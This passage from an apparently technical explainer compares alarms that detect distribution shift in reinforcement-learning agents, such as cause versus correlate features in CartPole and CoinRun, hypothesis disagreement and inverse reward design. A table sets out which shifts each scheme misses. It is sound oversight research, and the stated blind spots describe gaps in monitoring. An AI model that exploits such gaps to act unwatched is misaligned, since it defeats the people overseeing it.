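| Three times as heavy | 346 | 347 | 490 | 14 |

The policies with four features lost nothing in the test, and those with 12 lost nearly everything. With the heavy pole, though, the policy without the shortcut earned 144 points less in training. But nobody had to discover which features were causes, and the researchers didn't test an alarm.

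An alarm on the four physical features would not go off at the start of a test episode, because the cart and the pole are in familiar positions. This is correct for the policy that uses only those four features. For the policy that uses 12, the alarm could go off only after bad actions had tilted the pole unusually far, in an episode that lasts about 15 steps. So the right set of features for an alarm depends on the policy, even when the reward and its causes are the same.

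### What to monitor instead

An alternative is to monitor every plausible parent, including correlates that nobody has ruled out, because missing a true parent does more harm than including a spurious correlate. This suits a list of perhaps ten or twenty named variables. For longer lists, testing each variable separately avoids the dilution, but it can't detect decoupling, because −1 and +1 are both ordinary values. A developer could test pairs instead. With 101 features there are 5,050 pairs, and if the 5% false-alarm rate is divided among them, a pair needs a distance above 23 to raise an alarm. That detects the decoupling at a correlation of 0.99, where the distance is 200, but not at 0.9, where it is 20.

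Another approach keeps several hypotheses about the causes and raises an alarm when they disagree. De Haan and colleagues used a score, D(X), to choose which states to show an expert, and the same score could detect disagreement between policies. For rewards, the coin rule and the wall rule give the same predictions on every training episode but differ by 10 points when the agent reaches a coin with no wall nearby. Nuisance features can't cause false alarms unless one of the surviving hypotheses uses them.

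Inverse reward design applies this idea to planning instead of to an alarm. It samples weights from the distribution over intended rewards, scores each step at its lowest sampled value, and picks the route with the highest total. If the sampled values for lava are −5, 0 and +5, and a shortcut through one lava cell saves three steps at a point each, the shortcut is 3 points better on average but 2 points worse in the worst case, so the robot goes around. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes related options, such as preferring actions whose reward varies little across the samples.

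Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also built a test in which two sensors decoupled. The sensors' readings of the terrain matched in training, but in the test the first registered lava as grass and the second registered it as the target. A robot that took the written reward literally could head for the lava. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors registered as a target.

One weakness of the approach is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, even something good like a pot of gold. The researchers expect that asking the designer will work better than caution alone. The approach also needs at least one hypothesis that is roughly right. If the terrain came as color values, for example, there might be no weighted sum of them that expressed the designer's wishes. Finally, the inputs to the hypotheses must show that the terrain is new. The cautious robot still avoided lava well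 when the researchers described each cell by 50 raw numbers and fitted the written reward to those. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target before any hypothesis was applied.

Hypotheses can also agree and be wrong. If the cause and the correlate both rise to 4, rules based on each predict about the same reward, so they don't disagree, even though neither has much evidence at such values.

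A third option is to run separate alarms for the reward model and the policy, using the two parts of the joint distance. The reward alarm uses D²(cause) to check whether the causes have values that the reward model has seen. The policy alarm uses D²(correlate given cause) to check whether the feature that the policy follows still has its usual relation to the cause. At −1 and +1, the reward alarm scores 1 and the policy alarm 199. The policy alarm can't rely on the policy's own inputs alone, because the correlate by itself also scores 1.

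When the reward alarm goes off, the developer needs new reward labels or comparisons. The reward model may be fine when the policy alarm goes off, but the agent should hand over control. In CoinRun, it has to do so before it runs past the coin, and most help requests came too late.

To use separate alarms, the developer must know both the causes of reward and the features that the policy follows, which is more than the other schemes require. ReCCoVER tried to find those features by altering states and rerunning the policy. The coin's position may have to come from a separate detector, since the agent's features may barely represent it. Two independent alarms that each flag 5% of ordinary states will together flag nearly 10%. If the agent keeps learning, that rate may rise further even if the world doesn't change, because a better policy reaches new states.

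The next table shows each scheme applied to the shifts above, with a correlation of 0.99 and correct estimates of the causes that varied in training.

| Scheme | Cause at 4 | All nuisance means move | Cause and correlate decouple | First lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One distance on all features | Mostly missed | False alarm | Detected | Detected if constant features count |
| One test per feature | Detected | False alarm in about half of states | Missed | Detected if constant features count |
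| Estimated parents only | Detected | Silent | Missed | Missed |
| Disagreement between hypotheses | Missed if they extrapolate alike | Silent if none uses them | Detected | Detected if they differ about lava |
| Separate reward and policy alarms | Detected | Silent if the policy ignores them | Detected by the policy alarm | Missed unless someone adds lava |

Monitoring only the estimated parents makes most sense when the policy also receives only those variables, as in the CartPole test. A correlate can't mislead a policy that doesn't observe it, so there is no decoupling to detect. But the policy and the alarm then rely on the same list of parents, and if a cause is missing from that list, neither of them observes it.
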